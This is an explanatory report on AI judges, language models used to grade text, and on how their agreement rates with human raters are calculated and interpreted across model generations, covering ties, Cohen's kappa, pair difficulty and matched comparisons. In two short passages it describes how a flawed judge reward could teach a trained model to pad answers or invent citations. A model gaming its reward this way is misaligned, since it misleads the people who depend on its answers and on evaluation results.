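# Agreement between AI judges and human raters across model generations: what the rates show, and who moved toward whom

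## What AI judges are and why their agreement with people is measured

An AI judge is a language model used to grade a piece of text or choose the better of two. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", after large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Previously, only people did this work. These human raters include crowd workers, hired experts, and ordinary users who click on the answer they like more. The usual evidence that an AI judge can replace raters is its agreement rate with them, the share of items on which the judge and a rater give the same verdict.

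In one comparison from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had three models judge two answers to a question about what the central dogma of molecular biology is, what processes it involves and who named it. Both answers explain that cells copy DNA into RNA and build proteins from the RNA, and credit Francis Crick with the name. They are identical except that the researchers deliberately made the first answer list the two processes twice, once in a rewording that adds nothing. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose this longer answer as the more detailed one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, chose the shorter answer and cited the other's redundancy as its reason.

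The standard prompt in that study is a short instruction to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a brief explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. Only that letter is used to calculate the agreement rate. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists other formats besides the choice between two answers, including scores on a scale, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice selections. According to the survey, AI judges are appealing because the alternatives have drawbacks. Expert grading takes context into account but is expensive and hard to scale, while older automatic metrics mostly count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which works poorly for a story or a set of instructions.

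### Current uses

AI judges are most visibly used to score benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls them the dominant way of evaluating language models, and one prominent ranking partly supports this. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, averages nine evaluations. At least four of them, with 45% of the total weight, use a language model somewhere in the grading, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Others need none, because a test suite can check whether a program works. To assess the analysis in business reports, which a test suite can't do, the firm has a model compare two submissions and name the better one. It draws the model for each comparison from a panel of three (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to limit bias toward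 submissions from a judge's own model family. Older models are also still used as judges. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, grades the 5,000 conversations in the medical benchmark HealthBench.

Developers also use AI judges, less visibly, to filter the text from which new models learn. The web holds too many pages for people to grade, and grading them all with a large model would be expensive. Instead, a large model grades a sample, and a small model learns to predict those grades and applies them to everything else. *propella-1* (2026) credits FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of web text, with pioneering the method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German version. Its developers had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, score 500,000 web documents for coherence, information value and educational quality, then trained a small model for each of the three. For coherence and information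 value, they kept only documents with the top score. "Quality" in this kind of filtering means whatever the judge scores highly, and *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each new dimension of quality needs new annotations, which usually come from a language model too.

AI judges also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, a simple program can compute the number. For an essay or a piece of advice, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and ask a judge whether the answer meets each one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual way of adding up the verdicts:

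reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria judged true) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3 for telling the reader to see a doctor, and minus 2 for inventing a citation. An answer that names the interaction, doesn't recommend a doctor and invents a citation scores (5 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.375. A judge that missed the false citation would give it 0.625 instead, and training would then reinforce inventing citations.

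Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count many variants of this scheme, some of which require very little from human raters. For tasks that a program cannot check, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to take the conventional approach of collecting many human ratings and training a separate reward model on them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that in the V4 series, the model being trained judges the answers itself against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. Other developers involve experts more. *Thomson* (2026), on training models for tasks such as drafting and transactional work, calibrates its judges against the preferences of subject-matter experts. But experts cannot review the judge again after every change to its prompt, rubric or underlying model, so the developers first run a quick check of whether its scores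 are consistent enough to train on. This check does not establish that the scores still match the experts' preferences.

### How agreement became the licence

Some verdicts, called checkable labels, can be tested against a known correct answer, so nobody needs to ask whether the judge agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about a shopper's bill for ten books. The answers were $115 and $295, and GPT-4 declared $295 correct, but the right total is $280. A rater who skipped the arithmetic and also picked $295 would have agreed with the judge, and both would have been wrong.

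Most of the work that developers give AI judges offers no such check. Choosing the better of two travel essays, for example, is a matter of preference, and the verdict is a preference label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) states that human judgement defines the correct label in these cases. AI judges are therefore tested by how often they agree with people. Human preference is the gold standard but "notoriously slow and expensive to collect", according to *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, a 2023 post from LMSYS, the group behind the Chatbot Arena voting site. People also disagree with one another, so no substitute could match all of them. If a model matches a rater about as often as a second rater would, replacing the second rater with the model seems to lose nothing. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had reached this point, agreeing with raters over 80% of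 the time, the same level as between raters.

Recent papers still use that figure. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns an AI coach for dental hygiene, cites it as background for using AI judges. *MindTailor* (2026), on emotional support, measures its judges against the 2023 rates of agreement between raters. Those rates came mostly from graduate students comparing chatbot answers, which is quite different from comforting a person in distress.

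Other researchers collect their own evidence. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, had six people label 90 cases, two to a case. The judge matched a person in 86.7% of comparisons, and the two people matched each other in 88.9%. The paper concludes that the judge was about as consistent with people as people were with each other. That is a fair reading, though with only 90 cases the human figure could easily be off by three points.

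*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) pointed out that there was no standard rule for how closely a model must agree with people, and proposed a statistical procedure. Omar and colleagues have since extended it to data in which different people label different items. Their test draws several human labels for each item, three for example, and computes how well the people agree beyond chance. It then replaces one human label per item with the model's label and computes agreement again. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If the human panel scores 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its disagreement is 0.40, so the panel that includes the model may score as low as 0.56 (for panels of the size used to set the margin). The test repeats this on many random resamples of the data, and to pass, the model must stay within the margin in about 95% of them.

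Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, about 35%, and in 95 of 201 when each model used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. So even if AI judges match people on average, that is weak evidence that a particular judge can replace human raters on a particular task.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the field made correlation with human judgement its main criterion without asking which aspects of human judgement the models track. They borrow a distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences between random errors, which partly cancel out, and systematic errors, which all point the same way. An agreement rate does not separate the two. Suppose two judges each match raters 80% of the time, but one misses at random and the other misses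 whenever the longer answer is the worse one. Their agreement rates make them look like equally good substitutes for a rater, but a model trained on rewards from the second will learn to pad its answers.

### What "human" can mean

An AI judge's agreement with "humans" can mean agreement with at least three different things. The first is the label, or the verdict a rater entered. The second is the preference behind the label, or what the rater liked or was looking for. The third is the rater's values, meaning what the rater would endorse given time to think and the relevant facts.

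Another case from Zheng and colleagues shows how a rater's hasty label can differ from their considered verdict. A user asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One answer repeats itself and explains nothing. The other gives three tidy examples, and GPT-4 preferred it, calling it relevant and accurate. But its first example warns that the purchases may push up mortgage rates, when buying bonds tends to push rates down. A rater with no training in economics would very likely choose the same answer, because they want a clear and truthful explanation and believe this is one. On reflection the rater might still choose it, since the alternative is useless. But if the alternative were a duller answer that got interest rates right, the hasty label and the considered verdict could easily differ.

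Labels can also misrepresent raters' preferences when the task is poorly explained. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and undefined criteria, which led raters to understand the task differently from the researchers who set it. An agreement rate is calculated only from the labels, so what it implies about preferences or values depends on how accurately the labels reflect them.

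The *reference judgement* on an item is the verdict a person would endorse on reflection, without having been influenced by a model. Researchers cannot observe it directly, but they can approximate it, for example by giving raters more time, better information or expert help. The definition excludes model influence to provide a fixed point of comparison for judging whether people or models have moved. It therefore also sets aside improvements, such as when a model's explanation corrects a rater's honest mistake.

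### The question of who moved

Researchers keep comparing new models' judgments with people's as the models are released. In this report, a *model generation* means the models released in roughly the same year. Norman and colleagues, for instance, tested 21 judges: four from 2024, nine from 2025 and eight from 2026.

Studies compare AI judges with two kinds of human verdicts. *Frozen labels* are verdicts collected once and reused in later studies. Norman and colleagues scored all 21 judges against the verdicts that raters had given for the 2023 study, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) similarly used 2,000 older votes from Chatbot Arena. Researchers collect *fresh labels* for the study at hand, as the EUDAIMONIA team did. Frozen labels cost little to use and keep the human verdicts constant, but they also preserve the original raters' tastes and mistakes. Fresh labels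 show what people think now, after several years in which many of them have used chatbots.

If agreement rises from one model generation to the next, the models may have moved toward human values, but people may also have moved toward the models. In that case, the evidence for replacing human raters with AI judges would partly measure the models' influence on people.

An agreement rate can change because the model, the people, the items or the statistic changed, so a different rate alone doesn't show that either the model or the people moved. A newer model may notice errors that an older one missed. Raters may have come to like the way chatbots write, or may have seen a model's suggestion while they worked. The new test may contain more pairs in which one answer is plainly better, and almost everybody agrees on those. A researcher may also have dropped the ties before counting, which can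 raise the rate even if no verdict changes.

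## How the 80 percent figure was obtained and what can change it

The claim that AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 to compare chatbots. The set has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and the humanities. Every question has two turns. In one, the chatbot is told to write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and then to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

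Six models of widely varying ability answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 was the strongest. LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training for conversation, wrote the repetitive answer about the Federal Reserve's bond purchases.

Then 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, compared the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. They were paid $20 per 20 questions. They worked from nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, could skip up to five questions, and could see a reference solution for some of the mathematics and reasoning problems. They were told on the voting page to use the tie button sparingly, and were shown GPT-4's verdict if they had disagreed with it. The researchers collected about 3,000 votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) made the votes public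 with code for calculating agreement, and later studies reuse them as fixed labels.

Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users put their own question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer. The votes came from 2,114 IP addresses. Because each user votes on their own conversation, these votes can't show how often people agree with each other, so the comparison of GPT-4 with human-human agreement comes only from MT-Bench.

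Because the main figures compare individual votes, they slightly favour a model that votes with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human-human agreement on that question is one third. A model that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its rate is two thirds.

### What happened to the ties

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it preferred the same answer both times, that answer won. If its preference flipped, the researchers recorded a tie. They calculated agreement in two ways. The first counts every vote and treats a tie as a third possible verdict, so two judges voting at random would agree 33% of the time. The second drops every comparison in which either judge's verdict was a tie, which raises agreement by chance to 50%.

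| Who is compared with a rater | Ties counted | Either side's ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench, first turn** | | |
| GPT-4 | 66% of 1,343 votes | 85% of 859 |
| Claude-v1 | 54% of 1,341 | 85% of 648 |
| Another rater | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| **MT-Bench, second turn** | | |
| GPT-4 | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| Another rater | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |
| **Chatbot Arena** | | |
| GPT-4 | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 |
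| GPT-3.5 | 54% of 3,061 | 83% of 1,567 |
| Claude-v1 | 53% of 3,062 | 84% of 1,475 |

The figure of over 80% comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 and the raters agreed about two thirds of the time. The claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other holds in both columns, although GPT-4's small lead disappears in the second turn when ties are counted.

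Dropping ties removed 484 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and the raters, and these were the hardest to agree on. The percentages in the table imply about 886 matches overall and about 730 among the comparisons without ties, so GPT-4 and the raters matched in about 156, or roughly a third, of the 484 comparisons where either called a tie. The raters did no better with each other, matching in about 66 of 242 such comparisons.

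The right-hand column can obscure large differences between judges. On the first turn, Claude-v1 and GPT-4 both matched the raters 85% of the time in that column, but Claude-v1 was 12 points behind when ties were counted, probably because its preferences depended much more heavily on answer order. When Zheng and colleagues gave the judges pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 kept its verdict after the swap only 24% of the time, against 65% for GPT-4. The calculation treated flipped verdicts as ties and excluded them, so Claude-v1's 85% covers only the comparisons where it chose the same answer in both orders.

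The number of ties also depends on the prompt. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built 100 pairs of answers that both reached the right conclusion, but one answer in each pair left out or weakened a step of the evidence while displaying citations. Two human annotators both preferred the more complete answer in 91 pairs. The researchers then told AI judges, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations. The judges stopped rewarding the citations, but they also began to call ties on pairs where people saw a clear difference. An agreement rate that excludes the judges' ties would not reflect this loss.

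A tie is sometimes the correct verdict. In another of their samples, both annotators called the answers equivalent in 183 of 200 pairs that differed mainly in how they displayed sources. A judge that called those 183 pairs ties would be right, but a rate that excludes ties would not count them.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

Zheng and colleagues also grouped the non-tied votes by the pair of models that wrote the answers. For pairs with similar win rates, GPT-4 and the raters agreed on about 70% of the votes. Agreement rose to nearly 100% as the gap in win rates widened.

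A standard model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, explains why. It assigns every answer a strength, and the probability that a rater prefers the stronger of two answers depends only on the gap between their strengths:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

A rater prefers the stronger answer 60% of the time at a gap of 0.4 and 90% of the time at a gap of 2.2. Two raters who follow this model independently agree when both pick the stronger answer or both pick the weaker one. This happens 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) at the smaller gap and 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) at the larger one, even though the raters are equally competent in both cases.

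An overall agreement rate therefore depends partly on the mix of pairs. Five of the 15 possible pairings in MT-Bench include LLaMA-13B, which lost most of its comparisons. The public votes are on answers from 2023, so anyone who scores a new judge against them keeps the same mix. A study that collects new labels on answers from current chatbots could find a lower rate even for a better judge, because those answers may be much closer to each other in quality.

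Brocai and Becker (2026) show in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that it also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong. They simulated judges that all matched people on exactly 60% of pairs. Some made their errors evenly, and others mainly on pairs of texts far apart in quality. The more the errors fell on those pairs, the worse a judge's final ranking of the texts matched the true one. A judge that sometimes prefers a terrible answer to a good one is much less useful for ranking chatbots than one that guesses on close calls, which can be adequate.

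### Correcting for chance

Some agreement is luck. With two equally common labels, two people who label at random agree half the time, and with three they agree a third of the time, as Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, point out. A raw rate of 70% is therefore more impressive with three labels than with two. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the usual correction:

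kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their own proportions of A, B and tie but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Take an invented example in which a person and an AI judge compare the same 100 pairs:

| | AI: A | AI: B | AI: tie | Total |
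|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: A** | 33 | 6 | 1 | 40 |
| **Person: B** | 6 | 33 | 1 | 40 |
| **Person: tie** | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| **Total** | 48 | 48 | 4 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 33 + 33 + 2 = 68 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.68. The person says A 40% of the time and the AI judge 48% of the time, so by chance both would say A on 0.40 × 0.48 of the pairs. Adding the same product for B and for ties gives the expected agreement:

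(0.40 × 0.48) + (0.40 × 0.48) + (0.20 × 0.04) = 0.392

Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.392) ÷ (1 − 0.392), or 0.47.

Dropping the person's ties from the same 100 verdicts leaves 80 pairs with 66 matches, or 82.5% agreement. Dropping the AI judge's ties too leaves 78 pairs and raises agreement to 84.6%. Agreement expected by chance on those 78 pairs is 50%, so kappa is 0.69. A report could therefore give this judge's agreement rate as 68%, 82.5% or 84.6%, and its kappa as 0.47 or 0.69, without an arithmetic error.

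### The puzzle of GPT-5.4's kappa

Norman and colleagues scored GPT-5.4 against the MT-Bench votes and report 83.6% agreement with ties excluded, but a kappa of 0.457. All 21 judges in their study show a similar gap, ranging from 34 to 41 points. They call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to raw agreement not correcting for chance.

Chance correction alone cannot produce the gap between 83.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.457. With observed agreement of 83.6%, kappa is 0.75 if expected agreement is one third and 0.67 if it is one half. A kappa of 0.457 would require expected agreement of about 70%. With two labels, the people and the model would both have to favour the same side in about four out of five comparisons, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

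The two numbers probably describe different sets of comparisons. According to the paper, the agreement rate excludes items that humans judged a tie, whereas the 2023 method also dropped the AI judge's ties. The paper mentions no such exclusion for kappa, and its discussion treats MT-Bench as having three labels (A, B and tie), with an expected agreement of about one third. It does not explicitly say that the kappa calculation includes ties. But if ties are included, a kappa of 0.457 and an expected rate of one third imply observed agreement of about 64%, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties counted.

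Two other results in the paper support this reading. One comes from RewardBench, a test in which every pair has a chosen and a rejected answer, so the reference labels contain no ties. GPT-5.4's agreement there is 94.0%, which should give a kappa of 0.88 if expected chance agreement is one half. The reported value is 0.879. The discrepancy appears on MT-Bench, where people could call ties.

The other involves Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that Norman and colleagues also report. Alpha pools both sides' labels before calculating expected agreement, so with this much data it differs noticeably from kappa only if the two sides use the labels at different rates. For GPT-5.4, the two coefficients are identical to three decimals on the tests without human ties. On MT-Bench, alpha is lower, at 0.443, as would be expected if people called ties more often than the model did. A bias toward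 the first answer could also separate the coefficients, but Kimi K2.5 has almost no such bias and shows a similar gap (kappa 0.461, alpha 0.446). The invented table above has the same pattern, with 82.5% agreement when the person's ties are dropped, a kappa of 0.47 and a slightly lower alpha.

On this reading, GPT-5.4's 38-point gap overstates how much chance inflates agreement, because only about half of it comes from correcting for chance. Including the ties again lowers agreement from 83.6% to about 64%, and correcting for chance then gives a kappa of 0.457. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa is still sound.

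The 64% is an estimate. If GPT-5.4 hardly ever called a tie, expected agreement would be nearer 40% and observed agreement about 67%. Neither figure shows whether GPT-5.4 is better or worse than GPT-4 was, because GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, with a changed verdict counted as a tie, whereas GPT-5.4 gave a single verdict per pair for this calculation. Norman and colleagues plan to release every individual verdict, so anyone could then compute both statistics on the same items.

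### When nearly every label is the same

Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court's test for such cases has four steps, including whether the interference with speech was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students independently marked whether each step was present in the model's assessments, for 240 steps in all. They agreed 97% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.14. (This is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and it measures agreement among the students alone.)

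The reason is that almost every step was present. The published figures imply that the students marked a step as missing only 13 times in 720 marks. People who marked steps as missing at random, at that rate, would agree about 96.5% of the time, so 97% is barely better than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier give a similar example. If one of two labels makes up 95% of the verdicts, expected agreement is 90.5%, so two raters who agree 90% of the time have done worse than chance. When both sides use the labels in similar proportions, balanced labels lower expected agreement, rather than raising it as Norman and colleagues write.

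Raina and colleagues call the low kappa a known artefact and regard the students' agreement as strong. This is reasonable if the question is whether the steps were usually present. But the 13 "missing" marks were spread over 11 disputed steps, and the three students never all agreed that a step was missing. The study therefore offers little evidence that they could recognise a missing step, which the low kappa reflects and the 97% figure does not.

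Some researchers, such as Zhao and colleagues, avoid kappa when the human labels are lopsided and report other coefficients instead. One of these sets expected agreement at one half for two labels, however rare one of them is. For the law students, it would turn 97% agreement into 0.94, while kappa is 0.14 for the same marks. Readers therefore need the counts of each label as well as the coefficient.

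When two labels are equally common, 80% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.60, so a gap of that size can arise without one label dominating. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and connects the difference to cases where one category dominates.

### How a rate can rise while nobody judges differently

Reported agreement between an AI judge and human raters can rise from one study to the next even if neither the judge nor the raters change how they judge. The simplest way this can happen is for the later study to drop ties. Dropping ties raised GPT-4's agreement with human raters by 19 points on the first turn of MT-Bench.

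The later study could also contain easier pairs. If the judge and the raters agree on 70% of close pairs and 98% of distant ones, their overall agreement is 84% when the test has equal numbers of each and 91% when three quarters of the pairs are distant.

Labels can become more lopsided because chatbots improve. Suppose 80% of older answers met a yes-or-no criterion, such as following the requested format. Two graders who ticked "yes" at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of answers. If 95% of newer answers meet the criterion and the graders tick "yes" at random at that rate, they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is zero in both cases.

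Choosing a different human reference can have a similar effect. The healthcare review describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Switching from the majority standard to the at-least-one standard would raise the reported agreement rate by 32 percentage points.

The treatment of answer order is harder to spot. Suppose people chose a winner in each of 100 pairs, and an AI judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers in 30 of them. On the other 70, it agrees with people 62 times. If researchers show the judge each pair once, in random order, it will also agree with people on about half of the 30 unstable pairs, so the rate will be about 77%. If they show it both orders, count the unstable pairs as ties and drop them, the rate is 62 out of 70, or 89%. If they count the unstable pairs as ties but drop only pairs that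 people called ties, each unstable pair counts as a disagreement and the rate is 62%.

Flips are also most common on close pairs, so dropping the flipped pairs makes the test easier. Brocai and Becker had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts that teachers had rated for readability. When the order of the texts was swapped, the model kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs that the teachers' ratings placed furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest ones. Publishing the flip rate separately can keep this effect visible. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people and models judge advertising in chatbot answers, does this with its "swap error".

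## Why agreement among human raters is not a fixed ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between humans as the most that any machine could reach, an idea older than AI judges. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of programs that sort tweets in 13 languages by sentiment, took as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a program's performance. The results for Albanian and Spanish seemed to support this, since the program did barely better than chance yet came very close to the annotators' level of agreement with each other.

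An AI judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. When two raters disagree, either of them may be the odd one out. A judge with no quirks of its own disagrees with a rater only when that rater is the odd one out, which happens less often. So if two competent people match on 81% of items, the other 19% may still have settled answers, and a machine's higher score need not be luck. Richie, Grover and Tsui made this point in the title of a 2022 simulation study, "Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance", which *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites.

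A model can also exceed the supposed ceiling by learning the habits of particular raters. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) is about models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies found agreement of up to 88% between experts. That ceiling did not hold on one widely used dataset, because a single team had labelled it and a model can learn to reproduce one team's judgement.

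### What a judge gains by siding with the majority

Suppose an item has two possible verdicts, and each rater independently picks the more popular one with probability p. As in the Bradley-Terry example, two raters agree whenever their picks coincide:

human-human agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A judge that always gives the popular verdict matches a rater whenever that rater gives it too:

judge-human agreement = p

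No judge can do better on that item, since the other verdict would match only 1 − p of the raters. If three quarters of people prefer one answer, two raters agree 62.5% of the time, and a judge that follows the majority agrees with a rater 75% of the time. This 12.5-point lead is the largest possible. The lead disappears when everyone agrees or when people split evenly.

The ceiling for a whole test therefore depends on how the disagreement is spread over the items. On the first turn of MT-Bench, raters agreed with each other 81% of the time with either side's ties dropped. If every item was equally contested, p² + (1 − p)² = 0.81 gives p = 0.894, so the best possible judge would reach 89%. If instead raters were unanimous on 62% of the items and split evenly on the other 38%, they would match on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 81%. The best judge would match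 raters at the same rates, so its ceiling would also be 81%. Any other mix that produces 81% human-human agreement puts the ceiling between 81% and 89%.

GPT-4's 85% on the same questions falls inside that range, so it is not superhuman. A judge could score 85% by sharing the raters' taste and applying it more consistently. Taken at face value, the figure rules out the second scenario, in which no judge could exceed 81%. Even this is uncertain, because the human rate comes from 479 comparisons and could be off by three or four points, and GPT-4's rate leaves out its flipped verdicts, which probably fell mostly on close pairs.

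### Real disagreement is uneven

Data with several raters per item show how the disagreement is actually spread. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional script writers to write everyday dialogues, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Language models then proposed the next turn, and five people rated each proposal. The resulting dataset is called UPHELD. All five raters agreed on about a quarter of the items. The researchers then checked how often an AI judge matched the most common human score:

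| Raters who gave the most common score | Judge answering yes or no | Judge using a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

The two judges' scores are not comparable with each other, because a five-point scale offers more ways to miss, but both judges did much better where people agreed. In the last row, all five people agreed, so a perfect judge would score 100%. Human disagreement therefore cannot explain the misses there, which were 7% for the yes-or-no judge and 37% for the five-point judge. In the other rows, a miss could mean that the judge erred or that it took a side that many people would also take.

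Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found the same dependence in four sets of labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. They tried to predict whether a model would match a given rater from the spread of human labels on each text and the rater's gender, race and education. Disagreement among the raters was by far the strongest predictor. They point out that part of this is arithmetic, because any one label matches fewer raters when their labels differ. The rest may be because some texts are hard for both people and models. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends splitting the results by how uncertain the human labels are, since a single overall figure can hide where a judge goes wrong.

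In one recent case, the AI judge agreed with each human rater more often than the raters agreed with each other. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade chatbot answers about government restrictions, such as detention without charge, on a scale from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Two graduate students in machine learning both graded 100 of these answers. GPT-4.1 gave the same grade as the first student on 80 answers and as the second on 62, while the students gave the same grade as each other on only 56.

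A judge's average agreement with the two students can exceed the students' agreement with each other. The students gave the same grade on 56 answers and different grades on the other 44. A judge that matched both students on the 56 and one of them on each of the 44 would average 78% agreement, the highest rate possible. GPT-4.1 averaged 71%, which is well above the students' 56% agreement with each other but below that maximum. It agreed much more often with the first student than with the second. With only two raters, we can't tell whether the first student's standard is the common one or just one that GPT-4.1 happens to share.

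Agreement between human raters also varies with the question, even within one study. When Samway and colleagues asked four computer science students for their own views on 20 of the restrictions, pairs of students chose the same grade only 21% of the time. One student never chose "strongly endorse", and another chose it for 40% of the scenarios.

### Scoring judges and people against the same reference

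A judge can also appear to beat people because researchers often score it against the average or majority verdict of several raters, but score the raters against one another. A combined verdict is easier to match than a single person's because individual quirks partly cancel out.

Under the two-verdict formula, two raters who each pick the popular verdict 89.4% of the time agree on 81% of items. The majority of three such raters picks the popular verdict about 97% of the time. A fourth rater, equally likely to pick the popular verdict as each of the other three, would match that majority on 87% of items. This is six points above the human-human rate of 81%, only because the fourth rater is compared with a majority instead of another individual.

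Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured the effect on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer. On task quality, which is whether the answer met requirements that a rater could verify, the correlation between a judge and a single rater averaged 0.418. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The correlation between two raters was 0.474, so the judges were below the human level. When the researchers compared the judges with the mean of all three raters instead, the correlation rose to 0.519, which would have put the judges above the human level.

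Averaging alone accounts for the whole rise. If k raters' scores are about equally variable and any two raters correlate at h, then

correlation with the mean = correlation with one rater × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × h))

For three raters and h = 0.474, the multiplier is 1.24, and 0.418 × 1.24 is 0.519.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by holding out one rater and scoring both that rater and the judge against the mean of the other two. Their results, reported as angles, convert to correlations of about 0.49 for the average judge and 0.55 for the held-out person, the same order as in the comparison of single raters. The best of the five judges reached about 0.57, slightly above the held-out person, so a judge can still do better than a rater after a matched comparison removes its head start.

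### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* uses a matched comparison to decide formally whether a judge can replace human raters. The test needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one rater aside and, for each item, calculates the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the excluded rater. With three raters, if the remaining two say A, the judge says A and the excluded rater says B, the item counts in favour of the judge. A tie counts in favour of both.

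This gives two probabilities: the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the absent rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. The researcher then subtracts an allowance from the rater's probability, because human labels cost more. The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. If an expert's probability is 0.85, for example, the judge's must exceed 0.65 by more than chance would explain. The researcher repeats this with each rater set aside in turn and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

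So an AI judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the human raters it replaces. Researchers set the allowance by weighing cost, and those who care more about accuracy can make it smaller.

The paper also proves that, for labels such as A, B and tie, the best-scoring judge is the one that always gives the raters' majority vote, as in the two-verdict case above. This judge can never do worse than an absent rater, and it would get full marks even though it repeats every mistake that most of the raters made.

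None of the six models in the study passed on a set of MT-Bench comparisons labelled by three experts. GPT-4o matched the majority label most often, 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. These rates don't establish human-level performance, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. GPT-4o's failure doesn't prove it was worse than the experts either. Each expert had labelled only about 82 comparisons, and a judge fails whenever there is too little data to rule out a shortfall larger than the allowance.

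### When a model makes the panel agree more

In the successor test by Omar and colleagues, swapping a model's labels into the human panel raised agreement in 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed. They take this to suggest the model is a better choice than another person from the same pool.

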